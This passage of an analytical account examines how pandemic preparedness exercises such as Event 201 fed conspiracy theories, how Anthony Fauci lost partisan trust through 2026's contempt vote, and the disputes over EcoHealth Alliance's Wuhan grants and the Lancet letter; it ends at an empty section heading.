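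Only one of the six exercises came close to a real event. Counting Dark Winter as a second would be a stretch. A few months after it, someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators and killed five people, but anthrax does not spread from person to person, and that spread was the main difficulty in Dark Winter's smallpox scenario. If any biological emergency counts as a match for any exercise, matches will be easy to find.

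The exercises were more accurate about weaknesses in the response. *Dark Winter*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, records a 2001 finding that American hospitals, public health agencies and vaccine makers had no capacity to handle a sudden surge. That was still largely true in 2020. After Clade X, the centre's director, Tom Inglesby, said the exercise was meant to give new decision-makers in the Trump administration some experience, HeraldNet reported. He added that several administrations had left many of the hard issues unresolved.

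### From a headline to a film

The accusation began on 24 January 2020, when few Americans had heard of the new virus. InfoWars, Alex Jones's conspiracy website, published a headline saying that the Gates Foundation "& others" had predicted up to 65 million deaths. It also suggested that the foundation had funded the owner of a patent on the virus. As *New Coronavirus Wasn’t ‘Predicted’ In Simulation* explains, the patent covered a weakened virus for vaccinating chickens, and the foundation had not paid for that work. Three days later, a Facebook user posted pictures of toy coronaviruses the organizers had handed out at the exercise. The toys were real, but PolitiFact rated the post "Mostly False" because they did not commemorate the new virus.

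The first "Plandemic" film, released in May 2020, relied mainly on Judy Mikovits, a researcher known for discredited work on chronic fatigue syndrome. The second, released on 18 August, centred on Event 201. According to The Quint, it opened with footage of the exercise and later set clips of the participants next to news reports from the real pandemic on the same subjects. Facebook and other large platforms had removed the first film, and the director used the removal to publicise the second. Pages with a combined following of more than three million shared links to the sequel.

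The film's main witness was David Martin, who runs a company that appraises patents. In April 2020 he had cited Event 201 while claiming that people in software, data science and social media "built COVID-19". By August he was mostly blaming government agencies, but he still used Event 201 as evidence. Because the exercise brought together officials, companies and foundations, accusers could use it against whichever group they suspected.

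The word "rehearsal" reached a wider audience the next month, when the rapper Pitbull called Event 201 "a complete rehearsal" on a music podcast, according to Full Fact's *US rapper Pitbull wrong to claim Event 201 was ‘rehearsal’*. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer who campaigned against vaccines, developed the idea at greatest length in his 2021 book *The Real Anthony Fauci*, which presented two decades of exercises as training for the suspension of civil liberties. He also told the comedian Theo Von in an interview that Event 201 showed officials already knew about the pandemic. Science Feedback replied in *Event 201 isn’t evidence that authorities knew or planned the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) that coronaviruses had been a known danger since SARS and that Kennedy had offered nothing to connect the exercise with the real virus.

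Kennedy became US health secretary in February 2025, in charge of the department that had run Crimson Contagion. That month, a witness drawing on Kennedy's account told the North Dakota Legislature (2025) in written testimony that Gates had organized Event 201 for a "biosecurity cartel".

### Whether the correction worked

The Johns Hopkins centre responded promptly, publishing its statement on the day of the InfoWars headline. Its main point, that the exercise had made no prediction, was correct and easy to check on video. But the statement had two weaknesses. The centre repeated the figure of 65 million deaths in order to disown it, and The Post Millennial, a conservative Canadian site, quoted that sentence and wrote that the centre had "quietly released" it. The centre also stressed that the modelling inputs for the invented virus were not similar to those for the new one. This was a narrow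 point about modelling, and it became less convincing once doctors found that people with mild symptoms were spreading COVID-19, as in the scenario. The centre would have done better to acknowledge the resemblance and explain why specialists had expected it.

Fact-checkers made that argument repeatedly, but the claim persisted. Lead Stories' *Pandemic Simulation Does NOT Prove Bill Gates Had Advance Knowledge* (2023) addressed a video that was still circulating more than three years after the statement. By then people were also making the claim about other exercises. According to PolitiFact, they presented Catastrophic Contagion as preparation for a pandemic that elites had planned. Science Feedback reported that an Instagram video did the same with SPARS in January 2024. That month Jones called Disease X a "genocidal kill weapon", according to Lever's *WEF 'Disease X' session fans pandemic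 conspiracy theories* (2024).

People who said that SPARS and Catastrophic Contagion were plans had made a testable prediction, which failed when 2025 passed without either pandemic. The failure seems to have done little to weaken belief in the theory. Natural News' *NIH Emails Show Years of Coordinated Pandemic Planning Before COVID-19* (2026) still treats ordinary preparation as suspect. Health Impact News' *Is an AI False Flag Event being Planned to Rival the COVID Scam?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, taking reports that AI executives were preparing for a catastrophe as a sign that someone might be planning to stage one.

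The correction did not stop the claim, but it may have helped some people. Reporters had an accurate answer within hours, and the claim's survival among committed believers is weak evidence about everyone else who heard it.

### The recommendation on false messages

A more reasonable complaint concerns the seventh recommendation. The hosts wanted governments to work with media companies against misinformation, partly by developing the ability to "flood media with fast, accurate, and consistent information". They also wanted media companies to ensure that "false messages are suppressed", including by technical means. Critics read this as a plan for censorship and could cite what the platforms did later.

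In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said the virus was man-made. It stopped in May, as more scientists called for a proper investigation of a possible laboratory accident. That month FactCheck.org, which worked with Facebook on misinformation, revised its article on the second "Plandemic" film. The original cited a scientific consensus that the virus had occurred naturally and a paper whose authors did not find any laboratory scenario plausible. The update said the exact origin remained unknown and quoted 18 scientists who considered both an accident and natural spread viable. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's co-founder, told Congress that White House officials had repeatedly pressed his company in 2021 to take down some COVID-19 content, including satire.

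The recommendation can be defended, because rumours can kill people during an epidemic. In September 2014 villagers in Guinea murdered eight members of a team that had come to teach them about Ebola, because they believed such teams were spreading the disease. Most of the recommendation was about spreading good information through employers, faith leaders and health agencies. There is also no good evidence that the platforms removed posts because of Event 201. The advice was public and not binding, and the platforms had their own rules and faced pressure from many governments.

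This answers the charge of a secret plan, but not the objection to the advice itself. The hosts proposed suppressing false messages without saying who would decide what was false, or how anyone could appeal a mistaken decision. The critics were right that this was a serious omission, because the authorities will sometimes be wrong in a new epidemic, when the evidence is thin and changes quickly.

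### What became of the planners

The accusations did not end the planners' careers. Gelfand's *Emergency Response* describes how the centre's staff worked on the pandemic throughout 2020. Inglesby, who had helped design Dark Winter and was on the Event 201 team, joined the Biden administration as an adviser on COVID-19 and was coordinating its testing programme by early 2022. He then returned to run the centre. Caitlin Rivers, another member of the Event 201 team, helped set up a forecasting centre at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Haines, one of the players in the exercise, became director of national intelligence in January 2021.

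The ordinary explanation for these appointments is that during a pandemic, a government hires people who have studied pandemics, but someone who already believed in a plot could see the appointments as rewards.

The accusers attributed the exercise to Gates, one of the most famous men in the world, although Toner, a little-known doctor, had led it and had more to do with the invented coronavirus than anyone else. InfoWars put Gates's foundation in its headline, and the North Dakota witness named Gates as the organizer. If people had simply been suspicious of whoever seemed to foresee COVID-19, Toner should have been their main target.

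## How Anthony Fauci went from shared trust to a contempt vote

Fauci was a much larger target than Toner. He had publicly predicted an outbreak, and when COVID-19 came, he was the health official Americans most often saw explaining it. In the spring of 2020, Republicans and Democrats trusted him about equally. By the summer of 2026, a Republican committee chairman was asking the Justice Department to prosecute him.

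### The 2017 speech and its two uses

At Georgetown University on 10 January 2017, Fauci warned of a "surprise outbreak". Healio's *Trump warned about inevitable infectious disease outbreak* (2017) reported that he also expected Trump to face existing problems such as influenza and HIV. He said Zika might return that summer and a new influenza pandemic might occur, then asked, "What about the things we are not even thinking about?" He gave no date more specific than "the next few years".

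Three of the outbreaks during Fauci's 32 years in office came under President Obama: the H1N1 influenza pandemic, Ebola and Zika. The fight over money for Zika prompted his call for an emergency fund. Obama had asked for $1.9 billion, Republicans in Congress refused, and officials had to take almost $600 million from funds meant for Ebola.

Party politics already affected the forum. Ronald Klain, a Democrat who had coordinated Obama's response to Ebola, criticized Trump's near silence on Zika and said that the risks had "never been higher". But he also praised Republicans who had supported global health programmes and asked both parties to cooperate.

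In the spring of 2020 Trump's critics circulated an article about the speech as proof that he had been warned. Snopes confirmed that the article was genuine, and Fauci had directed his warning at the incoming administration. But he was speaking to a university audience, and Trump could not have learned from the speech what to do in January 2020. Better evidence that Trump's team knew of the general danger comes from three days after the speech, when Obama's officials led members of the incoming team through an exercise that included an influenza pandemic.

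Other people shared the same words as proof that Fauci knew what was coming, asking how he could have had "no doubt" about an outbreak three years ahead without inside information. But outbreaks are common enough that such a loose forecast was almost certain to come true. Trump's critics and Fauci's accusers both treated a generic warning as a specific one, though they wanted to draw opposite conclusions from it.

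### What the polls measured

Pollsters worded their questions about Fauci differently, so their figures do not form a single series. KFF (2020), a non-profit that studies health policy, asked how much people trusted him "to provide reliable information on coronavirus". Its headline figures combine the answers "a great deal" and "a fair amount". YouGov, polling for The Economist, asked whether people trusted his medical advice.

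KFF's question produced higher figures than YouGov's. In late March 2020, KFF found that 78% of Americans trusted Fauci, while YouGov found 56% that month. One likely reason is that many people had no firm opinion. In YouGov's July poll, 51% trusted his medical advice, 21% distrusted it, and more than a quarter did neither. People with a vaguely good impression of him could tell KFF they trusted him "a fair amount" without being ready to say they trusted his medical advice.

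| Date | Pollster and subject | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | YouGov, medical advice | 56% | 49% | 64% | 56% |
| 25–30 March 2020 | KFF, reliable information | 77% | – | similar to Republicans | 78% |
| 5–7 July 2020 | YouGov, medical advice | 38% | 45% | 68% | 51% |
| 28 August–3 September 2020 | KFF, reliable information | 48% | – | – | 68% |
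| By spring 2022 | KFF, reliable information | about 25% | – | – | about 50% |
| September 2025 | YouGov | 11% | 34% | 70% | – |

Later accounts usually date KFF's first figures to April 2020, but the figures appear to come from interviews on 25–30 March, which KFF labels as early April in its records. The 2022 figures are rounded and come from a Washington Post article that Political Wire quotes.

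Both pollsters found that Republicans' trust in Fauci fell during 2020. In YouGov's polls, the share who trusted his medical advice fell by 18 points between March and July. KFF found a fall of 29 points between its spring and September polls. Democrats' trust changed very little. It rose from 64% to 68% in YouGov's polls, but that could be chance, since the margin of error was about three points for the whole sample and larger for each party's supporters. The gap between the parties grew from 8 points in March 2020 to 30 in July, and reached 59 in September 2025.

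Fauci lost the trust of nearly all Republicans and a good number of independents, but about as many Democrats trusted him as at the start, so it is misleading to say that he lost the country's trust. The 2025 figures probably reflect how people remembered the pandemic, because by then he had been retired for almost three years and was giving little medical advice.

### Trump, schools and the first fall

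Republicans and Democrats still trusted Fauci about equally when his quarrel with Trump began. According to Opinium's *US*, a report on presidential polling from spring 2020, 77% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats trusted him. Trump called Fauci "extraordinary" in March. On 12 April, Fauci told CNN that earlier restrictions could have saved lives, and Trump reposted a message that ended with a call to fire Fauci.

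On 12 May, Fauci told a Senate committee that officials should be cautious about assuming schools could reopen safely in the autumn. Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky and a doctor, replied that Fauci was not the "end-all" and should not be the one to decide. Fauci said he had never claimed to be the "end-all". The next day Trump called Fauci's remarks "not an acceptable answer", particularly about schools.

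In his memoir, *On Call* (2024), Fauci describes an angry telephone call with Trump in June 2020, after Fauci had said publicly that protection from a vaccine might not last long. Trump told Fauci that he loved him, but that his remarks had held back the stock market and cost the country a trillion dollars. By July Trump was saying openly that he disagreed with Fauci, and the two no longer met in the Oval Office. White House aides had also given reporters a list of statements they thought Fauci had got wrong.

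The fall in Republican trust fits this timing well, but in the same months people were losing their jobs, protesters were demanding that states reopen, and masks were becoming a sign of party loyalty. A Republican who opposed restrictions on principle could have turned against Fauci without any signal from Trump.

KFF's figures for Deborah Birx strengthen the partisan explanation. Birx coordinated the White House's response to the virus, appeared at the same briefings as Fauci, and gave much the same advice. She spent the summer of 2020 urging governors to require masks. That September, 70% of Republicans still trusted her, compared with 48% who trusted Fauci. Trump had called her "pathetic" in August for saying how widely the virus had spread, but he had not attacked her week after week. Only 53% of all adults trusted Birx, so Democrats and independents must have trusted her much less than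 Republicans did.

This comparison covers only two people, and they differed in more than their relations with Trump. Fauci gave far more interviews than Birx and was better known. Republican trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also fell by 30 points over the same period, so not all of the change was about Fauci personally. But if Republicans had been reacting only to the advice, they should have turned against Birx as well.

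### Masks

Fauci's critics begin with his advice on masks. In an interview broadcast on 8 March 2020, he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask". On 3 April the CDC advised people to cover their faces in public, and Fauci soon supported this. In June he explained that health officials had worried about a shortage of masks for hospital staff. Critics concluded that he had lied in March to protect supplies, and asked why they should believe what he said next.

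He had mentioned the shortage in the March interview too, but a private email suggests that it was not his only reason. On 5 February 2020 Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, asked him whether to take a mask on a trip. He replied that a typical drugstore mask was not very effective at keeping out the virus, and advised her against wearing one. Journalists obtained the email in 2021 through a freedom of information request. He probably believed what he told the public, since one traveller's mask would not have affected national supplies.

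Fauci later said he changed his mind because the shortage had eased, there was better evidence that masks worked outside hospitals, and researchers had found that many infected people spread the virus without symptoms. These are reasonable grounds for new advice. In 2023 he returned to Georgetown and told an audience that it is hard to stay credible when "the truth based on data will change as the data changes", according to Georgetown University's *5 Lessons Dr. Fauci Learned From the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

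He was still at fault for how certain he sounded. In March 2020 scientists knew little about how the virus spread, and it was hard to see why masks that hospitals urgently needed would do nothing for anyone else. He could have said that masks might help a little, that hospitals needed them first, and that the advice might change. That would have been accurate and would have made April's change much easier to explain.

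### The herd immunity figures

The critics have a better case on herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that an infection stops spreading widely. In 2020 Fauci usually said that 60% to 70% of the population would need to be immune. Later that year he raised the figure to 70% to 75%, and in December to 75% to 85%. When Donald McNeil, a reporter at The New York Times, asked him about the change, Fauci said it was based partly on new evidence and partly on polls showing that more Americans were willing to be vaccinated, which had made him think, "I can nudge this up a bit."

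In the simplest model the share of people who must be immune is

H = 1 − 1/R₀

where R₀ is the number of people whom one infected person would infect, on average, if nobody were immune. If R₀ is 2.5, H is 60%. If it is 3.3, H is 70%. Most early estimates for the original virus were in or near this range, which is where Fauci's first figures came from. For H to reach 85%, R₀ has to be about 6.7.

Nobody knew R₀ precisely, and a more contagious variant had just appeared in Britain, so Fauci had scientific grounds for a higher figure. He told McNeil that the true range was probably 70% to 90% and that experts should be humble about it. The variants that spread in 2021 made the higher estimates look more accurate. In 2022 he co-wrote a paper arguing that classical herd immunity might not apply to COVID-19 at all, because the virus kept changing and immunity faded.

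None of this excuses Fauci for nudging the figure, because people took it as an estimate of a fact about the virus, and he had chosen it partly for its effect on them. Anyone who learned this had good reason to wonder which of his other numbers he had adjusted. He volunteered the explanation, which counts in favour of his honesty, but only after months of giving the figures.

### The Great Barrington authors

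In October 2020 Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard published the Great Barrington Declaration, which called for an end to most general restrictions. The three scientists proposed that people at low risk should live normally and build up immunity through infection, while governments protected the old and the sick. Fauci called the idea "nonsense" and very dangerous.

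Four days after the declaration appeared, Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Fauci's superior, emailed Fauci about the "three fringe epidemiologists". Collins wanted a "quick and devastating published take down" of their argument. Fauci replied with a magazine article that criticized it. The emails became public in December 2021. Critics saw them as evidence that the two officials who controlled much of the country's medical research money had set out to discredit scientists who disagreed with them.

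Fauci had strong objections to the proposal itself. It never explained convincingly how to separate vulnerable people from everyone else when many old people live with their families or depend on carers who go home at night. Regulators authorized the first vaccines about ten weeks after the proposal, and many of the people who caught the virus in those weeks could have avoided the risk by waiting.

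But the authors were right to insist on the harm restrictions did, above all to children. Collins has since accepted part of this. He said at a public discussion in 2023 that health officials had put infinite value on saving a life from the disease and none on how badly their measures disrupted other people's lives. Fauci and Collins were entitled to argue against the declaration, but they should have argued as one side in a real dispute, especially since it was partly about how to weigh lives against schooling and work. Bhattacharya became director of the NIH in 2025, and Fauci's old institute now reports to him.

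### School closures and vaccine mandates

Fauci has often replied to complaints about lockdowns that he had no power to order them. In April 2023 he challenged The New York Times to show him a school or a factory that he had shut down. He was formally right, because he ran a research institute, the CDC wrote the national guidance, and governors and school boards made most of the decisions. He had also said in November 2020 that officials should close bars and keep schools open.

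His influence was greater than that answer implies. In October 2020 he told students at the College of the Holy Cross that he had recommended to Trump that the country be shut down once the virus was spreading widely. Governors and school boards listened to him because he was the most trusted doctor in the country. An adviser with that much influence shares responsibility for the advice, although others made the decisions and some districts kept schools closed long after he had called for them to open.

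Vaccine mandates set off another dispute in 2021, when Fauci was President Biden's chief medical adviser. That May, he said that vaccinated people became a "dead end" for the virus. This was a reasonable summary of the early evidence, but within weeks the Delta variant was infecting many vaccinated people, who could then pass it on. In September, Biden ordered vaccination for federal workers and announced a rule for large employers, which the Supreme Court blocked in January 2022. The vaccines still protected well against severe illness, but the case for mandates rested heavily on protecting others, which the vaccines now did less well.

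At a House hearing in June 2024, Representative Rich McCormick, a Republican doctor from Georgia, played a recording in which Fauci predicted that universities and large companies would require vaccination. Fauci said that when life becomes difficult enough, people "lose their ideological bullshit" and get vaccinated. People who had lost a job over a mandate heard contempt in this. In an interview with congressional investigators that January, Fauci had agreed that researchers should study whether mandates had made people more reluctant to get vaccinated.

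### The House findings and the remark about science

In December 2024, the Republican majority on a House subcommittee collected many of these complaints in a final report of more than 500 pages. One of its best-known findings concerned the advice to stay six feet apart. Fauci had told investigators that the rule "sort of just appeared" and that he knew of no studies behind the exact distance. At the June 2024 hearing, he said that the rule came from the CDC and that he had meant only that nobody had tested the distance in a clinical trial. The subcommittee also accused him of encouraging scientists to play down a possible laboratory accident, which he called "simply preposterous". The Democratic members also disputed this accusation, saying the investigation had found no evidence for it.

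The finding on distance is a fair criticism of the government. Schools that had to keep desks six feet apart could not fit all their pupils, and in March 2021 the CDC cut the distance to three feet for most classrooms. The finding is a weaker criticism of Fauci, who did not write the rule, although he repeated it for a year without telling people how little evidence supported the exact distance.

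Fauci made his position worse in June 2021. Journalists had just published thousands of his emails, and Republicans were calling for him to resign. On 9 June he told MSNBC that attacks on him were, "quite frankly, attacks on science". In November he told CBS that his critics were really criticizing science "because I represent science".

He had some reason to say this. Many of the people who attacked him also rejected vaccines or thought the virus was a hoax, and a man later went to prison for emails threatening to kill Fauci and his family. But Bhattacharya and his co-authors were scientists who complained that Fauci had given poor scientific advice. A person could also accept everything Fauci said about the virus and still think schools should have opened sooner.

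### Which disputes came first

KFF found that Republican trust in Fauci fell from 77% to about 25% in two years, a drop of 52 points. Republicans had already lost 29 of those points by early September 2020, before the Great Barrington dispute, the interview about herd immunity, the vaccine mandates and the remark about science, so they can't explain most of the fall.

Of the main complaints, only the change of advice on masks and the early restrictions came soon enough to explain the first part of the fall in Republicans' trust. They probably did some damage, but Democrats heard the same advice and kept trusting Fauci, and Republicans kept trusting Birx, who also recommended masks. The later disputes probably mattered more in the second part of the fall, from 48% to about 25%. But many of them came after Fauci began working for a Democratic president in January 2021, so the polls cannot separate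 the effect of that job from the effect of what he said in it.

### The pardon and the diary

Fauci left the government in December 2022, but Republicans continued to investigate him. On 19 January 2025, the day before leaving office, Biden pardoned him for any federal offence he might have committed since 1 January 2014. According to OPB's *Senate Homeland Security committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress* (2026), Biden described the pardon as "preemptive" because prosecutors had not charged Fauci with anything. Fauci said he had committed no crime, but many of his critics took the pardon as a sign that he had.

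Days later Trump cancelled Fauci's federal security detail, although threats against him were increasing (Brandenburg, 2026, *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department*). The pardon also did not cover offenses under state law. In February 2025 at least 17 state attorneys general signed a letter urging Congress to act on Fauci (Office of the South Carolina Attorney General, 2025).

Pressure on Fauci grew again in the summer of 2026. On 13 July Senator Roger Marshall (2026), a Republican doctor from Kansas, asked the acting attorney general to appoint a special counsel to investigate federal funding for risky coronavirus research, the obstruction of congressional inquiries, and Fauci's role in disputes over the origin of the virus. He also asked for a review of whether Biden had personally authorized the pardon. OPB's *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related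 records* (2026) reports that Morens pleaded guilty in August to concealing records about coronavirus research, and that prosecutors did not charge Fauci in that case.

Paul, who by then chaired the Senate's Homeland Security committee, subpoenaed Fauci and published about 1,100 pages of notes Fauci wrote during the pandemic, which newspapers called a diary. In *A Senate committee voted to hold Fauci in contempt. Now what?*, Shaub (2026) writes that Fauci seems to have kept the notes on his work computer and that Kennedy, as health secretary, apparently gave them to Paul. An administration would normally review such notes and withhold confidential discussions before giving them to Congress. Shaub, a law professor who worked in the Obama and Biden administrations, thinks this one skipped that step to embarrass Fauci.

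Fauci's critics looked in the notes for signs of personal gain. The Daily Signal's *Louisiana AG Says State Could Pursue Fauci Over Deposition Statements* (2026) lists entries about book deals, named professorships, board positions and partnerships with private foundations. On 5 August Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, subpoenaed Fauci for records of such offers going back to January 2020. WUSF's *Florida's attorney general opens a civil probe into Dr. Anthony Fauci* (2026) reports that Uthmeier hoped to find evidence of fraud, deceptive trade practices or public nuisance.

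Some of this is fair to question. A senior official whose fame depends on a crisis has a stake in how people see his handling of it, and in 2021 Fauci accepted the $1 million Dan David Prize, a tenth of which winners give to young researchers. But one of the awards that Uthmeier cited was a research grant from Fauci's institute to the University of Florida, so it is not evidence that Fauci received anything. An offer of a professorship or a book contract also does not show that he changed his advice to get it.

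### The hearing of 29 July 2026

Fauci appeared before Paul's committee and refused to answer questions more than 100 times, citing his right under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution not to give evidence against himself. In his opening statement, he said Paul had called him only to get him to say something that would put him "behind bars", a phrase Paul had used himself.

Fauci refused even to say what day of the week it was or what colour his tie was, which looked absurd on television. Frank Bowman, a law professor at the University of Missouri, explained the probable legal reason in *Why was Fauci held in contempt for pleading the 5th* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026). If a witness answers some questions, someone could argue that he has given up the right to refuse others, so Fauci's lawyers had probably told him to answer none.

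Republican senators argued that he had no right to refuse, because the pardon had removed any danger of prosecution. Josh Hawley of Missouri cited *Brown v. Walker*, an 1896 case in which the Supreme Court said that a witness who has already been pardoned for an offence can no longer use the Fifth Amendment to avoid questions about it.

Fauci's defenders had three replies. The pardon covered only his conduct up to January 2025, so prosecutors could still charge him with perjury for any false statement at the hearing. It did not protect him from state charges, and several state attorneys general were already pursuing him. Trump and other Republicans had also questioned whether the pardon was valid.

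The last reply is especially awkward for Paul, because he had questioned the pardon himself, since Biden's staff had allegedly signed it with a machine. He could not easily argue both that the pardon might be worthless and that it protected Fauci so completely that he had to testify. The threat of state prosecution is probably the strongest of the three legally, because a federal pardon cannot remove it. Mark Osler, a law professor at the University of St. Thomas, noted that the committee could have offered Fauci immunity if it mainly wanted answers, but had not.

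His silence that day still deprived the public of any answers to reasonable questions about his advice, the Wuhan grants and his earlier testimony. People who already distrusted him could take his refusals to answer as a confession, although the law does not treat them as one.

### The contempt vote and where the case stands

On 6 August the committee voted 8–7, along party lines, to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress. The offence carries up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, according to *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress* (Greene, 2026). Congress cannot prosecute, so the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges.

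The usual next step is a vote of the full Senate, where supporters would have needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and had no realistic chance of getting them. Paul said he would avoid the delay and hand-deliver the committee's resolution to the department. Shaub argues that the law does not allow this. The 1857 contempt statute requires the full chamber to consider a committee's finding if Congress is in session. In *Wilson v. United States* (1966), a federal appeals court overturned contempt convictions because the House had skipped that step.

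A committee may be able to get around the rule when Congress is not in session by reporting the contempt to the president of the Senate, who can act alone in sending it to prosecutors. But in *Wilson* the judges said the full chamber must act if the witness committed the contempt during a session, as Fauci is accused of doing. Shaub thinks this passage was probably not essential to the court's decision, in which case later courts would not have to follow it.

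Earlier cases give Fauci some grounds for hope. In 2014 the full House held Lois Lerner, a former tax official, in contempt after she made an opening statement and then refused to answer questions. The US attorney in Washington spent almost a year on the case and decided that she had used the Fifth Amendment properly, but the Justice Department was then under a Democratic president. In 2017 a House chairman asked Trump's first Justice Department to prosecute Bryan Pagliano, who had helped set up Hillary Clinton's private email server. A committee had voted to hold Pagliano in contempt, but the full House had never taken up the matter. The department did not charge him.

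Two of Trump's former advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, went to prison for contempt of Congress under Biden. The full House had voted to hold both men in contempt, and neither had invoked his right against self-incrimination. Republicans can still reasonably say that Democrats made such prosecutions normal again.

On the evening of the vote, a Justice Department spokesperson confirmed that the department had received the committee's papers, according to WABE's *Senate committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt* (2026). Three weeks later the case had stalled. Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal article, reports that officials doubted the procedure would support an indictment. They said the department had a letter from Paul but no formal referral. Paul's office did not send its report to Vice President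 Vance, who is also president of the Senate, until 25 August.

Trump had said that "maybe" Fauci should be prosecuted, but the Journal's sources said he had not decided and did not consider the case a high priority. On 21 September Brandenburg, who runs the Georgetown institute where Fauci is now a scholar, was still urging the department to refuse the case. No indictment had been reported by early December 2026.

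## Peter Daszak and the scientists who studied the viruses they warned about

Senator Paul wanted to question Fauci about research grants to EcoHealth Alliance, Peter Daszak's organisation in New York. In 2014 Fauci's institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), gave EcoHealth a grant titled Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence. Over five years EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Daszak based his warnings on viruses that he and his partners had collected and tested, much as AI companies warn about systems they are building. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, people suspected that his research had started the outbreak, which was more plausible than his having known about it in advance.

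### What the virus hunters said before 2020

Shi Zhengli, a virologist at the Wuhan institute, led much of the fieldwork. In 2013 she, Daszak and their colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had grown a live SARS-like virus from a bat sample, and that it could enter human cells without first adapting to another animal. In 2017 her team described a cave in Yunnan, in southern China, where the bats carried all the genetic building blocks of SARS. The team warned that a similar disease could emerge. The next year they published blood tests of 218 people who lived near such caves. Six had antibodies that suggested past infection with a bat coronavirus.

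Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina worked out which of these viruses were dangerous. In 2015 he and his colleagues, including Shi, combined part of one of her bat viruses with a laboratory strain of SARS. The hybrid infected human airway cells, and the antibody drugs and experimental vaccine they tried gave little protection. Daszak told *Nature* that the result turned the bat virus into "a clear and present danger". The following year Baric's team described another of Shi's viruses as "poised for human emergence".

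The researchers thought this work would help prevent a pandemic. Sampling bats would show where the risky viruses were. Laboratory tests would pick out the few that could infect people, so that scientists could develop drugs and vaccines against the whole family in advance. Blood tests would show which communities the viruses were already reaching. Health workers could watch those communities for unusual illness and advise people to stay out of caves.

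Other scientists doubted the value of this work well before COVID-19. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, said of the 2015 hybrid virus that nobody could predict its path if it escaped. Baric's team had acknowledged that researchers must weigh the value of preparing for outbreaks against the risk of creating more dangerous pathogens. In 2018 Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen, who study how viruses evolve, argued that there are far too many animal viruses for anyone to predict which will cause a pandemic, and that the money for virus hunting would do more good if it went to monitoring people for new infections. All three later argued publicly that COVID-19 had a natural origin, so people who doubted the value of virus hunting did not necessarily believe it had caused the pandemic.

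On 9 December 2019, three weeks before Wuhan's first public statement, Daszak told a podcast interviewer that his group had found more than 100 new SARS-related coronaviruses. He said that some of these viruses infected human cells in the laboratory and that vaccines did not work against them. He was explaining why the work mattered, but accusers later circulated the interview as a confession.

### The end of the grant

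On 17 April 2020 a reporter asked Trump about American money going to the Wuhan laboratory, and he replied that his administration would end the grant "very quickly". NIH terminated it a week later. In June, Fauci told a House committee that NIH had cancelled the grant because it "was told to". Seventy-seven American Nobel laureates protested that politics was interfering with science.

In a January 2023 audit, the health department's inspector general found that NIH had ended the grant improperly, because it had given no valid reason and had not told EcoHealth how to appeal. But the auditors also found that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had properly monitored the work in Wuhan. NIH restarted the grant later that year in a smaller form, without the Wuhan institute.

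### Whether it was gain-of-function research

*Fauci Pleads the Fifth at Senate Hearing on COVID* (Popli, 2026) summarizes a dispute that has run since 2021. Paul and other Republicans say NIH paid for gain-of-function research in Wuhan that contributed to the pandemic. Fauci says NIH funded no gain-of-function research, as the government defines it, related to the virus that caused COVID-19.

Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, includes much routine virology, but the government's rules were narrower. In October 2014 it paused funding for work that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review that applied only to enhanced versions of pathogens already likely to spread widely and cause severe disease in people.

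NIAID staff asked EcoHealth in 2016 whether the pause applied to its plans. Daszak argued that it did not, since nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected people, and he promised to stop and report if a hybrid grew much better than the original virus. NIAID accepted this. In a later experiment in Wuhan, mice infected with a hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original bat virus. EcoHealth's report on that year's work was due in September 2019 but didn't reach NIH until August 2021. EcoHealth said NIH's online system had locked it out, but officials found no evidence of a fault.

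In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan through EcoHealth under the "generic" meaning of the term, but that the rules did not regulate that kind of research. Fauci's denial was therefore defensible under the official definition, but it would have given a false impression to anyone who took the words in their ordinary sense. Whether the work caused the pandemic is a separate question. NIH has said that the viruses in the experiments it funded were too different from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

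### The Lancet letter

On 19 February 2020 *The Lancet* published a letter in which 27 scientists praised China's health workers and condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The signatories, including Daszak, declared no competing interests and did not mention that his organisation had funded coronavirus research in Wuhan.

US Right to Know, a campaign group, obtained emails showing that Daszak had drafted the letter and did not want readers to associate it with any one organisation. On 6 February he told Baric that neither of them should sign, so that the statement would have some distance from them. Baric agreed, saying it would otherwise look self-serving. Daszak signed anyway. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure from him in June 2021, sixteen months after the letter.

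Some of the stories the signatories condemned deserved it, including claims that China had built the virus as a weapon. But the letter treated every non-natural origin as a conspiracy theory, including an ordinary laboratory accident, which nobody had enough evidence to dismiss in February 2020. Shi herself told *Scientific American* that when she first heard of the outbreak, she wondered whether the virus had come from her laboratory, and that she hardly slept until she had checked its records and found no match.

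In May 2021 Baric and 17 other scientists published a letter in *Science* calling for a proper investigation of both explanations. Daszak had travelled to Wuhan that January on a WHO team studying the virus's origin. The team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but WHO's director-general said the question needed more investigation. Daszak knew the Wuhan laboratory better than almost any other Western scientist, which made him useful as a witness, but he should not have been one of the investigators.

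### The 2018 proposal

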